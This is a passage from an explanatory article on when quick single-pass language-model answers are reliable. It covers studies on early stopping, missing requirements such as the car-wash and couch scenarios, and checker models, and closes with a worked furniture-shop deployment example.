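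Checking what a model does after a trial answer may make quick answers more reliable. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) compared ways of stopping Qwen3 models after a trial answer. Stopping on confidence alone was the least accurate method, and it worked better to stop when the model tried to end its reasoning after the trial answer.

A system can also think longer when its actions stop working. Similarly, one officer in Klein's interviews ordered his crew out of a burning house when the water did not have its usual effect. Bailo's system used a reasoning model when, for example, the player was stuck or the game could not carry out the commands. The game kept running while the model reasoned, so 12 seconds of thinking took up 12 seconds of play. Following the reasoning model's plans through helped the player explore more of the map. A fixed rule to explore whenever the same problems were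 detected also helped, but the player died more often under that rule. No version reached the exit in 33 games.

### A quick check for a missing requirement

In Li and colleagues' paired scenarios, asking models what has to be true before their advice can work rarely made them better at telling whether a requirement applied, even though this is the obvious remedy for the car wash mistake. When the researchers asked GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions, it did no better where a requirement applied. Where the requirement was absent, it acted as if it applied 4.9 percentage points more often.

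Stating the requirement helped more for models that tended to miss it. A clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry" raised accuracy by 16 points for Llama 4 Scout and 12 for GPT-OSS-120B, compared with an irrelevant clause of similar length. Most of the stronger models gained 7 points or less. This suggests a check should supply a relevant fact rather than only ask the model to be careful.

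Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, suggest that a reminder may not be enough because a model can contain information that doesn't affect its answer. They used a probe to detect from the activations of two open models whether a requirement applied, with accuracies of 88% and 94.5%. When they copied activations from a prompt that stated the requirement into one that did not, one model moved strongly towards the right answer but the other barely changed.

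A follow-up question can also lead a model to correct a mistake. When Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?", it changed its answer in 19 of the 20 runs without special instructions. But the question points out the problem, and a user who knows to ask it has little need for the model's advice. Jo acknowledges that "Are you sure?" would have been a fairer test.

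Using a second model as the checker adds the risk that it will reject correct answers. Li and colleagues told a grading model which requirement each scenario involved. When the requirement no longer applied, the grader marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. Without that information, it made no mistakes. Anyone who adds a check should therefore test it both on requests that need it and on requests that don't.

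### Kahneman and Klein's conditions for models

Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for trusting intuition, regular cues and a proper chance to learn them, also help explain where quick answers from models are reliable.

Some tasks lack regular cues. Duan and colleagues asked models to predict how individual people had answered survey questions, given only demographic details such as age. Jev was right 37.7% of the time and took half a second per question, while the best reasoning model was right 40.4% of the time and took about three and a half minutes. If a person's demographic details are only weakly related to their opinions, more thinking can't make up for the missing information.

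Other tasks have regular cues, but models may not learn them well in training. Much of that training consists of predicting the next token in existing text, which gives immediate feedback on what someone wrote but not on whether the advice worked. A model probably learns from text about short trips that people walk them, which is usually right, but such text seldom explains that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed. Mathematics and programming offer better feedback because a program can check many answers and developers can reward the right ones.

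Medicine, finance and law seem to lie in between, with the best single-pass models 3 to 6 percentage points less accurate than the best text-writing models. GPT-6 Luna was among the top two in all three fields without reasoning, so the gap probably comes more from specialist knowledge than from thinking time. Single-pass models led when the evidence was in a long document supplied with the question.

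Practice without outside feedback can also reinforce errors. A fire commander who misjudges a fire may see the result, but Duan and colleagues trained their model on its own reasoning, with no outside signal to show when that reasoning was wrong. The training lowered the model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness on which its reasoning was weak.

The model must also be able to compute the answer in a single pass, and neither condition guarantees that. Division is regular and easy to mark, yet Jev often missed the exact answer.

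### Three requests

Suppose a furniture shop uses a language model to answer customers within ten seconds. The shop and its requests are invented, except for the couch, which comes from one of Li and colleagues' scenarios.

Suppose a customer writes that a table arrived with a cracked leg, and the system has to choose one of five departments to handle the message. The shop has thousands of past messages and knows where each one should have gone, so the cues are regular, the feedback is good, and a single pass is enough. Staff can use the past messages to set a confidence threshold and to test whether reordering the departments changes the choice. If the system's confidence falls below the threshold, the message goes to a person or a slower model.

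A request can closely resemble a common one but need a different answer. Suppose a customer who lives 200 metres from a shop has bought a couch and asks whether to carry it home or book a van. The shop often gets this question about lamps, and the short distance suggests carrying. The model may confidently recommend carrying the couch, and several samples may agree, so neither confidence nor agreement is a safe reason to skip a check. For every question about transport, the system should look up the item's weight and add it to the prompt, which takes a fraction of a second, because it can't rely on the model to detect which questions are unusual. Staff should also test the same question about a lamp, in case the system now recommends a van to everyone.

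A road closes at noon, and the manager asks for a new plan for four deliveries with one van. Two of the items need two people to lift them, and one customer has to leave by three. The shop has no similar cases to use for setting a threshold, and planning takes several steps. A ten-second limit could cut off the reasoning before the model has a usable plan. The system should acknowledge the request at once and let the model reason, while a simple program checks each proposed plan against the road closure, the staffing and the delivery times. If a plan fails, the program can return the unmet condition to the model. If no plan has passed by the time the van has to leave, the manager decides.
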